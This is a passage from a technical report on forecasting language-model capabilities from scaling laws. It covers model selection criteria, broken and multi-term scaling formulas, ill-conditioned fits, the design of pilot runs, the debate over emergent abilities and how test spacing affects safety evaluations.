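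Fitting the curve to more models would shrink that term but would not make the bound apply to the forecast. The bound covers the expected error on new points drawn at random from the same distribution as the old ones, and a model with a hundred times the compute of any earlier one is not such a draw. Some versions of the bound allow for a change of distribution by weighting each observed error by how much more common its scale is in the new population than in the old. For a model at 10^28 this means dividing by zero, because no model of that scale could have been in the sample.

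### What model selection can estimate

Analysts often choose between formulas with the *Akaike information criterion*, or AIC. When the size of the noise is known, one can write it as

AIC = χ² + 2p

where χ² is the sum of the squared misses, each divided by its sampling error, and p is the number of parameters. The formula with the lowest value wins. The penalty corrects for the fact that a fitted formula partly follows the noise. If the formula is right, χ² averages n − p for the data used in the fit, but n + p for fresh measurements at the same scales. Adding 2p makes up the difference. AIC thus estimates how well a formula would predict a repeat of the same experiment, with the same five amounts of compute.

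The *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC, replaces 2p with p·ln n. It approximates how probable the data are under each formula, averaged over the parameter values considered plausible before seeing the data. Each formula can also be given a weight proportional to e^(−BIC/2). The table applies both criteria to the running example. For simplicity, it uses a sampling error of 0.17 for all five log-odds and equal starting weights for the four polynomials.

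| | Line | Parabola | Cubic | Quartic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 4.9 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| BIC | 4.2 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Weight from BIC | 49% | 30% | 14% | 7% |

Both criteria choose the line, but not decisively. *Bayesian model averaging* keeps all four formulas and averages their forecasts with these weights, which gives about 78%. The result is sensitive to how n is defined, which has nothing to do with AI progress. Using the 1,000 individual answers instead of the five scores raises the penalty per parameter from 1.6 to 6.9, gives the line 96% of the weight and lowers the averaged forecast to about 71%.

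Holding out the largest models is closer to what a forecaster does. If we fit the three smallest models and predict the score at 10^26, two factors of ten beyond the largest of them, the line gives 44.6% and the parabola 55.0%. The actual score is 50.0%, with a sampling error of 3.5 points. The two errors are about equally large, so the test does not show which formula is better, even though their forecasts at 10^28 differ by nine points. The test can still detect formulas that extrapolate much worse. When we fit the four smallest models, the line and the parabola both predict 43.8% at 10^26, while the cubic predicts 35.4%.

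A hold-out test estimates how well a formula would have predicted the curve between the fitted models and the held-out ones. A forecaster who extends that result to 10^28 assumes that the next two factors of ten will be no harder to predict than the last two.

Model averaging might seem to avoid this assumption, since one can include formulas that bend after 10^26. But the data cannot change the weight of such a formula relative to one without the bend. By Bayes' rule,

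P(A | data)/P(B | data) = P(A)/P(B) × P(data | A)/P(data | B)

Let A be the straight line, and let B be the same line up to 10^26 and flat from there on. Both formulas have two parameters and give every observed score the same probability, so the last ratio is exactly 1. A forecaster who starts with 80% on A and 20% on B will keep those percentages after seeing the scores, and even after a million more questions. The averaged forecast is 66%, and the gap between it and 70.7% depends entirely on the initial 20%. Averaging is still worth doing because the forecaster has to state that 20% openly.

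### Formulas with breaks

A single power law cannot describe a curve that changes slope partway. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proposed a formula for such curves in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

Here y is a loss or error rate, x is a measure of scale, and ∏ᵢ multiplies together one factor for each break. Without breaks, the formula is a power law with a floor a. Each break adds three parameters. The number dᵢ sets the break's position, cᵢ the change in the exponent, and fᵢ how gradually the change happens. The factor is almost exactly 1 when x is far below dᵢ and behaves like (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ) when x is far above it, so the first break changes the exponent from c₀ to c₀ + c₁. Since cᵢ can be negative, the formula can also describe curves that get worse before they get better.

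Caballero and colleagues compared extrapolations from their broken neural scaling law with those from four simpler formulas, and theirs was the most accurate on about 69% of the image-classification tasks they tested. This is good evidence that real scaling curves bend and that extra parameters can help a forecast when the bend has already begun. They acknowledge that their formula cannot predict a sufficiently sharp break beyond the fitted points.

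Suppose, for example, that a break lies at d₁ = 10^27 operations, with c₁ = 1 and f₁ = 0.2. At 10^28 the factor is 0.1, so the break cuts the error above the floor by 90%. At 10^26 it changes that error by only 0.0002%, which is too small for any realistic measurement to detect. In the running example, the five scores are also too few to determine the six parameters of a formula with one break.

Theory might supply the shape of the bends, so that a forecaster need not fit each one separately. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, treat learning as the task of resolving many patterns of decreasing importance. A model with N parameters resolves these patterns up to a cutoff that grows as a power of N. From this they derive a loss made up of three power laws above the floor:

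L(N) = E + A₀·N^(−α) + A_g·N^(−(α+Δ_g)) + A_f·N^(−(α+Δ_f))

The first term dominates for very large models, and the other two are corrections. In the main case, A_g is positive and A_f is negative, so the corrections change the slope in opposite directions, and the curve can become steeper for a while before its slope settles. On curves calculated from the theory, a single power law had a median error of 26.93%, while the full expansion had a median error of 0.00005%. This confirms the derivation, but real models may not follow the theory.

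The two formulas make different assumptions about larger scales. In Zhao and Ren's formula, both corrections have larger exponents than the main term, so they fade with scale and the curve, measured above its floor, approaches a straight line on logarithmic axes. A broken scaling law allows another break at any scale. If both fit the same small models well, choosing between them requires judging whether the curve will bend again.

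### Different fits of the same formula

Even after choosing a formula, the forecaster may find that very different parameter values fit the data almost equally well. Statisticians call this the *Rashomon effect*, a term from Leo Breiman. In the running example, the parabolas with a sum of squared errors no larger than the straight line's give forecasts from 70.0% to 87.1% at 10^28. Least squares selects the one that gives 79.9%, but the others also fit at least as well as the line, which most forecasters would have accepted.

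*Ambiguous Fits* demonstrates the effect for loss curves. Its synthetic data set has ten losses at compute values between 10^17 and 10^21 operations, with 2% noise. Two fits of the power law with a floor had fitting errors that differed by less than 0.12%. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. The predicted losses differed much less, because a modest difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute where a curve is nearly flat. At that scale, predicted losses ranged from 0.120 to 0.239 across all fits whose fitting error was within 1% of the lowest.

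The data, which were built to be ambiguous, come from two power laws joined at 1.7 × 10^18 operations, where the exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33. At the forecast scale, the true curve's loss is about 0.045, below the whole range of near-optimal predictions. A single power law can approximate the drop in the exponent only with an added floor, which then stops the predicted loss from falling. The range therefore measures disagreement among fits of one formula, and it can exclude the true value when that formula is wrong.

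The usual fitting procedure returns only one solution, so it cannot find that range. *Ambiguous Fits* uses *branch and bound*, a method that rules out whole regions of parameter values at once. With compute as the only input, it first rewrites the formula as

L = E + C·r^s, with s = ln(x/x_min), C = A·x_min^(−α) and r = e^(−α)

where x_min is the smallest scale in the data. In this form, raising E, C or r can never lower the predicted loss at any observed scale. The search then proceeds as follows.

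1. Take a box of parameter values, meaning a range for each of E, C and r. The lowest corner of the box gives the lowest prediction for every run, and the highest corner gives the highest.
2. For each run, compare the observed loss with that range. If the predictions run from 2.5 to 2.7 and the observed loss is 3.0, every formula in the box misses by at least 0.105 in logarithm, or about 10%.
3. Combine these unavoidable misses into a lower limit on the fitting error of the whole box.
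4. Discard the box if this limit is worse than the best fit found so far. Otherwise split the box in two along its widest side and repeat.

The search ends when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance. To find the highest near-optimal forecast, a second search always examines the box with the highest prediction at the target scale. It discards boxes that cannot contain a near-optimal fit and stops when every formula in the leading box fits well enough. The same search in the other direction finds the lowest near-optimal forecast. For the three-parameter formula, each limit took less than a minute to compute. But the computation can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and for the five-parameter Chinchilla formula, the search required too much computation at a tight enough tolerance.

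The results on real data are therefore less certain. *Ambiguous Fits* ran the standard procedure from 3,125 starting points on four ladders of 81 to 149 runs, including the Chinchilla, Llama 3 and Delphi data. It then used an ordinary local search to look for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute, the extreme fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in how much compute they implied was needed to reach a given loss.

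Some of that spread comes from poor optimization. The standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the minimum, and a better fit would have left fewer alternatives that matched it. But a local search may also miss the most extreme alternatives. The spread shows that the standard procedure does not pin down a forecast so far ahead, but it does not measure how much ambiguity would remain after perfect optimization. The analysis also treats each loss as fixed, although training with a different random seed would have produced a slightly different one.

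### Why the floor is hard to estimate

Much of the ambiguity comes from the irreducible loss, the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows. Suppose that three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, have losses of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.4 (invented numbers). The second fall, 0.2, is half the first. If every later fall is also half the one before, the loss will fall by another 0.2 in total, to a floor of 2.2. An error of less than 1% in the last loss changes this estimate considerably. If the last loss is 2.42 and the falls keep shrinking by the new ratio, the floor is 2.27 and 0.15 of improvement is left. If it is 2.38, the floor is 2.11 and 0.27 is left, nearly twice as much.

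Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, observed this instability in real training runs. They fitted the same scaling law to several independent samples, each consisting of 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed well near the data, but their estimated floors varied widely, and the floor determines the forecast far enough beyond the data.

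In one case, the treatment of the floor reversed a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared two designs of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The designs differ in whether the layers that rescale the network's internal signals come before or after each block (*pre-norm* and *post-norm*). When each design had its own floor, the fitted curves predicted that post-norm would eventually do better, at sizes nobody had tested. When the two designs had to share one floor, which removed one parameter, the curves kept pre-norm ahead. Lourie and colleagues preferred pre-norm, partly because it did better near the data, where the fits are reliable, and partly because it was easier to tune. That seems sensible when the far end of the extrapolation depends on how the floor is treated.

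### Ill-conditioning and the number of parameters

The difficulty with the floor is an example of *ill-conditioning*, which means that very different parameter values produce nearly the same fitted values. Some combinations of small parameter changes strongly affect the fitted values at the observed scales, while in others the effects almost cancel. The *condition number* measures this as the ratio of the strongest effect to the weakest, for combinations of equal size. When it is large, a little noise in the data can cause a large error in the combination with the weakest effect, and the forecast may depend heavily on that combination.

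Sums of power laws are especially prone to this. Over a short range of scales, every slowly falling power law is nearly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of scale, so the data can't tell the terms of a sum apart. Zhao and Ren prove that their full three-term formula, which has seven parameters, can't be identified when the true curve is a single power law, because the exponents of the two superfluous terms then have no effect on the curve.

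Fixing the gaps between the exponents leaves five parameters, but the problem remains. If u is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest pilot model (a pilot model being one of the small models used for the fit), the condition number is at least a constant times

1/(Δ_g·u)²

as long as Δ_g·u is below 1. Halving the range of pilot models on a logarithmic axis therefore quadruples this minimum.

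Zhao and Ren tested the consequences on Pythia, a public family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They fitted formulas to the losses of the five smallest models, which have up to 1.4 billion parameters, and used the formulas to predict the losses of the three largest. The losses were measured on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

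| Parameters in the formula | Error on the pilot models | Error on the held-out models | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (power law without a floor) | 4.7% | 21.98% | 2.25 |
| 3 (power law with a floor) | 2.7% | 5.89% | 32.29 |
| 5 (three power laws with fixed gaps) | 2.1% | 33.4% | about 98,000 |

As the formula gains parameters, the held-out error falls and then rises, while the pilot error falls throughout. The two-parameter formula had no floor, so it predicted a loss 0.5 too low for the largest model. The five-parameter formula failed because the pilot models spanned only 1.3 orders of magnitude, too narrow a range to determine its extra terms. It failed even though Zhao and Ren dropped the worst-determined combination of parameters before fitting.

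The pattern is what one would expect, but it is based on three formulas and three held-out models from one family. On a second version of Pythia, trained on text without duplicates, the errors were 22.13%, 10.22% and 23.3%, so the simplest and the most complex formulas did about equally badly. Zhao and Ren suggest choosing the number of parameters from pilot diagnostics such as the condition number. Here, the condition number would have given a forecaster a reason to avoid the five-parameter formula. But it rose with every added parameter, so a forecaster who used it alone would have chosen the two-parameter formula, which also did poorly. A forecaster would have to weigh the condition number against the fit to the pilot models, and nobody has established how.

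Extra parameters in the fitted formula can help when there are many runs that differ in more than one variable. Zhao and Ren also used 245 runs from the Chinchilla study, fitting formulas to the models of up to 4 billion parameters and predicting the loss of the 24 larger ones. After they removed pilot runs with a loss above 3.15, the usual five-parameter power law had a typical error of 1.34% on the 23 larger models below the same threshold. A six-parameter formula, quadratic in the logarithms of model size and training text, had an error of 0.79%. It was fitted to 205 pilot runs, compared with five in the Pythia test. But far enough out, a quadratic will generally either turn upwards or send the predicted loss towards zero, so its success at moderate distances is no reason to trust it at large ones.

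The choice of runs also changed the fitted exponent. With all 221 pilot runs, the power law implied that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.67. Removing the 16 runs with high losses lowered the exponent to 0.56, and a fit that included the larger models gave 0.48.

### Choosing the pilot runs

Since the data limit how many parameters a forecaster can estimate, the choice of pilot runs matters as much as the choice of formula. One common design makes two parameters inseparable. Suppose that every run uses the same number k of tokens per parameter, so that D = kN. The Chinchilla formula then becomes

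L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β)

If α and β are equal, the two penalties merge into (A + B·k^(−α))·N^(−α), and A and B affect the predicted loss only through the sum in brackets. Training more models at the same ratio of text to size therefore cannot show how much of the loss comes from the model's limited size and how much from limited training text. If the exponents differ slightly, the terms can be separated in principle, but they are nearly indistinguishable over a realistic range of model sizes. Even with perfect measurements, we could not tell which term belongs to size and which to text, because swapping them gives the same curve.

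This does not harm a forecast for a larger model with the same ratio, because that forecast needs only the sum. It does matter if the developer wants to change the ratio. Suppose that α = β = 0.35 and that a model with a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, has a loss 0.70 above the floor. If size and text each account for half of that 0.70, ten times as much text would lower the loss by 0.19. If text accounts for all of it, the loss would fall by 0.39, and if size accounts for all of it, the loss would not fall. The runs with a fixed ratio are compatible with all three cases.

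The remedy is to vary size and text separately, for instance by training models of several sizes at each compute budget or by using several ratios of tokens to parameters. Varying the ratio separates the two penalties but does not determine the floor. All four ladders in *Ambiguous Fits* varied it, one of them from about 10 to 160 tokens per parameter, and their nearly equally good fits still disagreed at least 14-fold at 300 times the compute.

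A wider range of scales helps with both. If the five models in the running example lay between 10^25 and 10^26, evenly spaced and with the same sampling error, the standard error of the forecast at 10^28 would be 2.4 times as large for the line and 6.6 times as large for the parabola. Lourie and colleagues likewise recommend a few well-separated scales over many close together. For a formula with a floor, Zhao and Ren calculate how wider spacing affects an exponent estimated from losses at three evenly spaced scales, as in the example with 3.0, 2.6 and 2.4. When the spacing is small and the noise is low, the variance of the estimate falls with the fourth power of the spacing, so doubling the spacing cuts the variance about sixteenfold.

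Extending the ladder down to very small models widens its range and takes little extra compute. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million, if training text grows in proportion to model size. However, many researchers consider scaling laws unreliable for such small models. Lourie and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor tuning of *hyperparameters*, the training settings that developers choose in advance, such as the learning rate.

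One study fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. Using the best of 4 random configurations at each scale, no scaling law was visible. With 16 configurations the law was still too noisy to estimate, with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it predicted the larger models' performance accurately. The method of counting parameters made little difference by comparison.

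Poor tuning adds bias as well as noise, because it affects small models most. Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% among models with 134 million. Four random tries would therefore find at least one such configuration about 28% of the time for the small model and 73% for the large one. The small models will usually look worse than they could be, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast too optimistic. A more flexible formula would not correct this, since it would fit the distorted losses just as readily.

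Tuning effort also need not be equal at every scale, because the fitted line gives some runs more weight in the forecast than others. In the running example, an error of 0.1 in the log-odds at 10^26 moves the forecast at 10^28 by 0.1, while the same error at 10^24 moves it by only 0.02. Lourie and colleagues combine such weights with the cost of a run at each scale and the rate at which random search approaches the best configuration. Their plan puts very many runs at the smallest scale, where they cost little, and tolerates larger errors near the middle of the range. They have not yet tested it in practice. The plan also assumes the fitted formula is correct, so a developer who follows it still needs enough well-tuned runs in the middle to notice whether the curve bends there.

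## Do benchmark scores jump suddenly as models scale?

Scores on some benchmarks have stayed near chance while compute grew by several orders of magnitude, and then risen sharply. If most capability functions behaved like this, a realistic bound on their curvature would be so large that a forecast would rule out almost nothing. Researchers disagree about how many of these jumps come from the scoring method and how many reflect a sudden change in the models.

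### The emergence claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted such an ability. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero as compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23.

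Another of their examples, Word in Context, shows that a flat curve can be misleading. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 operations, did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, later did better than guessing without a major change of architecture.

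Some techniques also start to help only at a certain scale. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models trained with up to 7 × 10^21 operations worse at new tasks, and improved them only at about 10^23. Other researchers soon got the benefit in smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues do not treat the scale at which an ability emerges as fixed, because better training data can also lower it.

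The benchmark curves have few points. The two PaLM models on either side of the jump on the Word in Context benchmark differ about eightfold in compute, so we can't tell from the scores whether performance rose suddenly or gradually between them.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric produces the apparent jumps in benchmark scores. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right independently with probability p, and the benchmark gives credit only if all ten are right. The score is then p^10.

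| Success per token | Whole answer correct | Expected correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 5.6 |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 21 |
| 0.90 | 34.9% | 70 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 120 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 181 |

Improving from 0.50 to 0.70 per token barely changes the score, while the smaller improvement from 0.80 to 0.95 raises it by 49 percentage points. On a benchmark with 200 questions, the early part looks even flatter because the model in the first row would usually score exactly zero. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that when Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on addition problems, larger models got more of the digits right.

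All-or-nothing scoring hides early progress, but it cannot by itself make slow progress look sudden. Raising the probability of each correct token from 0.80 to 0.99 means cutting the loss per token from 0.223 to 0.010, about 22-fold. If halving that loss took 90 times as much compute, as it does for loss on general text under the original Chinchilla constants, raising the score on a ten-token answer from 10.7% to 90.4% would take almost nine orders of magnitude more compute. Under the same power law, longer answers would shift the curve to the right without making it steeper on a logarithmic compute axis. For the score to rise this much within one or two orders of magnitude of compute, the model's success on the relevant tokens must therefore also improve unusually fast.

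*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a more general version of the mechanism. Let each model have a hidden score that rises steadily with scale s,

z = a·log s + b

and let it solve a question once z exceeds a threshold τ. The result on that question is a step from 0 to 1, although z itself never jumps. Over many questions, the steepness of the score depends on how widely the thresholds are spread. Suppose that z rises by 1 per factor of ten and that the thresholds follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 1, the score takes 2.6 factors of ten to climb from 10% to 90%. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes about a quarter of one factor.

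Pooling easy and hard questions can also produce an apparent threshold. If models learn the easy half of a benchmark long before they make progress on the hard half, the combined score stays near 50% for a while and then rises again, even if each half follows an ordinary sigmoid.

### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the reply. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving at scales where the usual scores stayed near chance. But they doubted that a lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which do not require a long answer. The loss curves also did not show at what scale the scores would begin to rise.

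In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the reply that sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, using two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, they used two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer. All three measures improved markedly once pre-training loss fell below a certain value, so the threshold did not depend on all-or-nothing scoring.

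This is evidence of a sharp bend, a weaker claim than a jump, but a bend is enough to make a straight-line forecast from small models fail.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that models trained in the same way from different random seeds may fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. As scale increases, the share of runs with the ability can grow gradually, so the average over many runs looks smooth. A developer who can afford only one very large run could not tell from a forecast of the average whether that run will have the ability.

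*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and the vocabulary the models use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal mechanisms, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Some of the others happened during a single training run. These show that training can reorganize a model suddenly, but not that final scores jump as models get larger.

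Even where a continuous measure removes the jump, the all-or-nothing result may be the one that matters. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a cyberattack that fails at its last step may achieve nothing. Suppose a task requires a model to solve five problems in a row like those in the running example, with independent chances of success. The model at 10^26 operations would complete it 3.1% of the time. The straight-line forecast of 70.7% per problem at 10^28 implies 17.7% for the whole task, and the 95% range of 61% to 79% becomes 8% to 31%. The smoother score helps to predict the harder outcome, but the upper end of the range is nearly four times the lower end for the whole task, compared with 1.3 times for a single problem.

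### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

A continuous metric can still be hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, traces the steps in calculating a multiple-choice score to find where the score's relation to compute weakens.

1. The model gives the text of the correct answer some probability, out of everything it could write next. The logarithm of that probability is the (negative) loss on the answer.
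2. Dividing by the combined probability of all the available options gives the correct option's share.
3. The model gets the question right if no other option has a larger share.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues calculated how strongly each of these quantities correlates with training compute for each question in twelve benchmarks, using five model families. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 in step 1, but only about 40% did in step 2, and fewer in step 3. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlation, because it also depends on the shares from step 2.

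The relation weakens because steps 2 and 3 depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the correct option has a 40% share, the model answers correctly when three wrong options have 20% each, but wrongly when a single wrong option has the remaining 60%. A model can even start getting a question wrong while giving the correct answer more probability. For example, the probability of the correct answer might rise from 0.02 to 0.04 while that of one wrong option rises from 0.01 to 0.05.

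Loss forecasts cover only step 1. In the data, the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together, but for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a separate curve to each wrong option of each question as a possible remedy, but they leave open whether such curves would extrapolate well.

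### How many tasks scale predictably

Individual examples cannot show how common irregular curves are. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, therefore re-examined published results on 46 tasks. They plotted each task's score against the models' loss on held-out text and looked for tasks that closely followed

y = a·exp(c·x) + b

where y is the score, x is the loss, and a, b and c are fitted constants. This is a straight line after a suitable transformation of the loss. They found a close fit for 18 tasks, or 39%, and sorted the other 28 into five groups.

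| Shape | What happens as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | The score gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | The score changes direction |
| Noisy | The score improves, but with wide scatter |
| Trendless | The score shows no clear relation to the loss |
| Breakthrough | The score follows a sigmoid, which is hard to extrapolate before it rises |

The 39% figure depends on how tasks are counted. Lourie and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so other researchers might classify some tasks differently. They also count breakthrough tasks as irregular, although forecasters routinely use a sigmoid to relate loss to accuracy in two-step forecasts. This method could probably predict performance on some of those tasks, at least once the rise has begun. A sigmoid would not help with tasks where performance gets worse or changes direction.

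Some irregularities also come from how models are tested. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appear in two collections of results. On CommonsenseQA, the curve changed direction in one collection but was clean in the other, which used a different number of answer choices, among other things. BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, seemed to have no trend in one collection because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared in the other, where the range was wider. They left out another task because the testing software contained a wrong answer key.

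The relationship between loss and benchmark score also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve on the HellaSwag benchmark when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 appeared to do much better at equal loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the same change reversed which training text looked better.

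### Equal loss and equal capabilities

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found a much more regular relation when they kept the training data fixed. They compared over 6,000 *checkpoints*, saved copies of models at different stages of training, and related the loss on one text collection, L_x, to the loss on another collection or a benchmark, L_y:

L_y = K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

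E_x and E_y are the irreducible losses, and K and κ are fitted constants. Model size, context length (how much text a model can take in at once) and most training settings hardly affected this curve. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, which has a quite different architecture, made little difference, but changing the training data shifted the curve substantially.

Two Mamba models, each with about 420 million parameters, illustrate the effect of training data. One was trained on C4 and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Their average losses over several text collections were almost equal, at 3.61 and 3.63 respectively, but their losses on the correct answers to MMLU questions were 5.04 and 2.14. A transformer trained on FineWeb-Edu had an MMLU loss of 2.24, close to that of the Mamba model trained on the same data.

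These results concern loss on the correct answer, which is only step 1 of a multiple-choice score, so accuracy can be irregular even when the loss is regular. On ARC Challenge, for example, one Mamba model never did better than guessing, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the formula well.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues extend the claim from losses to capabilities, calling it the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (*perplexity* is the exponential of the loss). They checked it for the pre-norm and post-norm transformers described earlier. On several tasks that small models can partly solve, such as the easier half of ARC, both designs had about the same accuracy at the same loss. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that changing the training data breaks the correspondence.

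Under the correspondence, capability is a function of loss when the training data is fixed, but that function need not be smooth. Two models with equal loss could both be just short of the same breakthrough. A developer can use the correspondence to choose between two architectures without knowing the function's shape, because the model with the lower loss is further along the same curve. Forecasting a larger model's score requires knowing the shape, which was irregular for 28 of the 46 tasks. Forecasts across several years must also account for new training data and reasoning training.

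### Why averages are smoother

An average over many tasks can be smooth even if every task jumps. Suppose that scores on 50 tasks each jump by 40 percentage points, at model scales spread evenly over five orders of magnitude. Each jump moves the average by only 0.8 points, so the average rises steadily by about eight points for each tenfold increase in scale. Averaging over 50 tasks also shrinks independent random errors to about a seventh of their size on a single task. Earlier research that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues cite found clearer trends in averages over dozens of benchmarks than on individual tasks.

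The argument requires the jumps to occur at different scales. MMLU combines 57 subjects, from history to law, yet Wei and colleagues found that models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did substantially better. All the subjects use the same multiple-choice format, so learning to handle that format could have raised scores in many of them at once.

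*In-context learning*, the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt, could have a similar effect. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites research that attributes many apparently emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. If so, tasks that depend on in-context learning would tend to improve at the same scale, and their average score would still show much of the jump.

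Averaging also does not remove the problem with wrong options. The correct option is either chosen or not, so shifts of probability among the wrong ones don't cancel out as random measurement errors do. And a smooth average is little help to a forecaster worried about one capability, which could appear suddenly while the average moves by less than a point.

### Approximate continuity and the spacing of tests

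Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, relies on an assumption of "approximate continuity", which is that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. Capabilities could still change greatly within months if AI systems speed up AI research, because the inputs could then grow much faster. Since the assumption concerns general capabilities, a jump on one benchmark would not refute it. The evidence from losses and averages makes the assumption reasonable, but gives much weaker support for continuity in a single dangerous skill.

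Even a continuous curve can rise too quickly for evaluators to notice in time. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make this objection to safety frameworks that look for *precursor capabilities*, easier skills that should appear before dangerous ones. Early versions of the frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind explicitly relied on a gap between the two, sometimes called a safety buffer. If models cross that gap in less time than passes between tests, the dangerous capability can arrive before the next test.

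Suppose that a precursor appears when a developer has half the compute needed for the dangerous capability, and that the developer tests a model each time compute has grown fourfold. If the tests are otherwise randomly placed, there is only a 50% chance that one falls between the appearance of the precursor and that of the dangerous capability. Testing at every doubling would ensure that one does. It would not help if the two appear together, for example because both depend on the same missing skill. Barnett and Thiergart also consider this possible but don't estimate how often it happens.

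They also describe a jump that needed no additional training. In one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of a common type of software vulnerability. With better *scaffolding*, the software and tools around the model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. All three results come from the same amount of training compute, so assuming that scores change smoothly with training compute does not limit how far apart they can be.

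### Attempts to forecast emergence

When small models score near zero, forecasters can try to detect progress that the scores don't show. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models further on examples of the task. Scores then began to rise at a smaller scale, and adding more examples lowered that scale further. They fitted a formula to this shift and used it to estimate where the rise would begin without the extra training. On benchmarks where emergence had already happened, the method could in some cases predict whether models with up to four times the compute, about one year's growth in training compute, would do better than chance. The hinted scaling laws described earlier are similar, but they help the small models during the test instead of training them further.

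*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) addresses the different problem of predicting when an ability will appear within a single training run. The preprint begins with 466 runs that show *grokking*, in which a small network memorizes its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. The networks did modular arithmetic or recognized handwritten digits. Howe wanted an alarm that would sound before the ability appeared, and would sound in at most 5% of the runs where it never did.

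On runs similar to those used for fitting, the best alarm came a median of 10,400 training steps ahead, or 60% of the delay before the network generalized. Howe reports several failures as well:

- The same alarm stopped working when Howe changed the training procedure, because the signals that prevented false alarms no longer behaved in the same way.
- In one set of arithmetic runs, no alarm met the 5% limit. Runs that could never succeed showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before their breakthrough.
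- Alarm thresholds fitted to arithmetic did not work for digit recognition, or the other way round.
- A signal that had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning failed in a confirmation test. It had mostly been detecting the changes Howe made to the training procedure.

Howe then trained 30 very small language models that differed only in their random seeds, and studied when they acquired *induction*, the ability to continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text. Previous research had found that a component that attends to the preceding token forms first. Its appearance gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of training, and almost perfectly predicted the order in which the 30 models would acquire induction. A rule based on training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe fixed the forecast rule in advance and tested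 it on two new set-ups, where its 300-step intervals contained the time when induction emerged in 10 of 10 and 9 of 10 runs.

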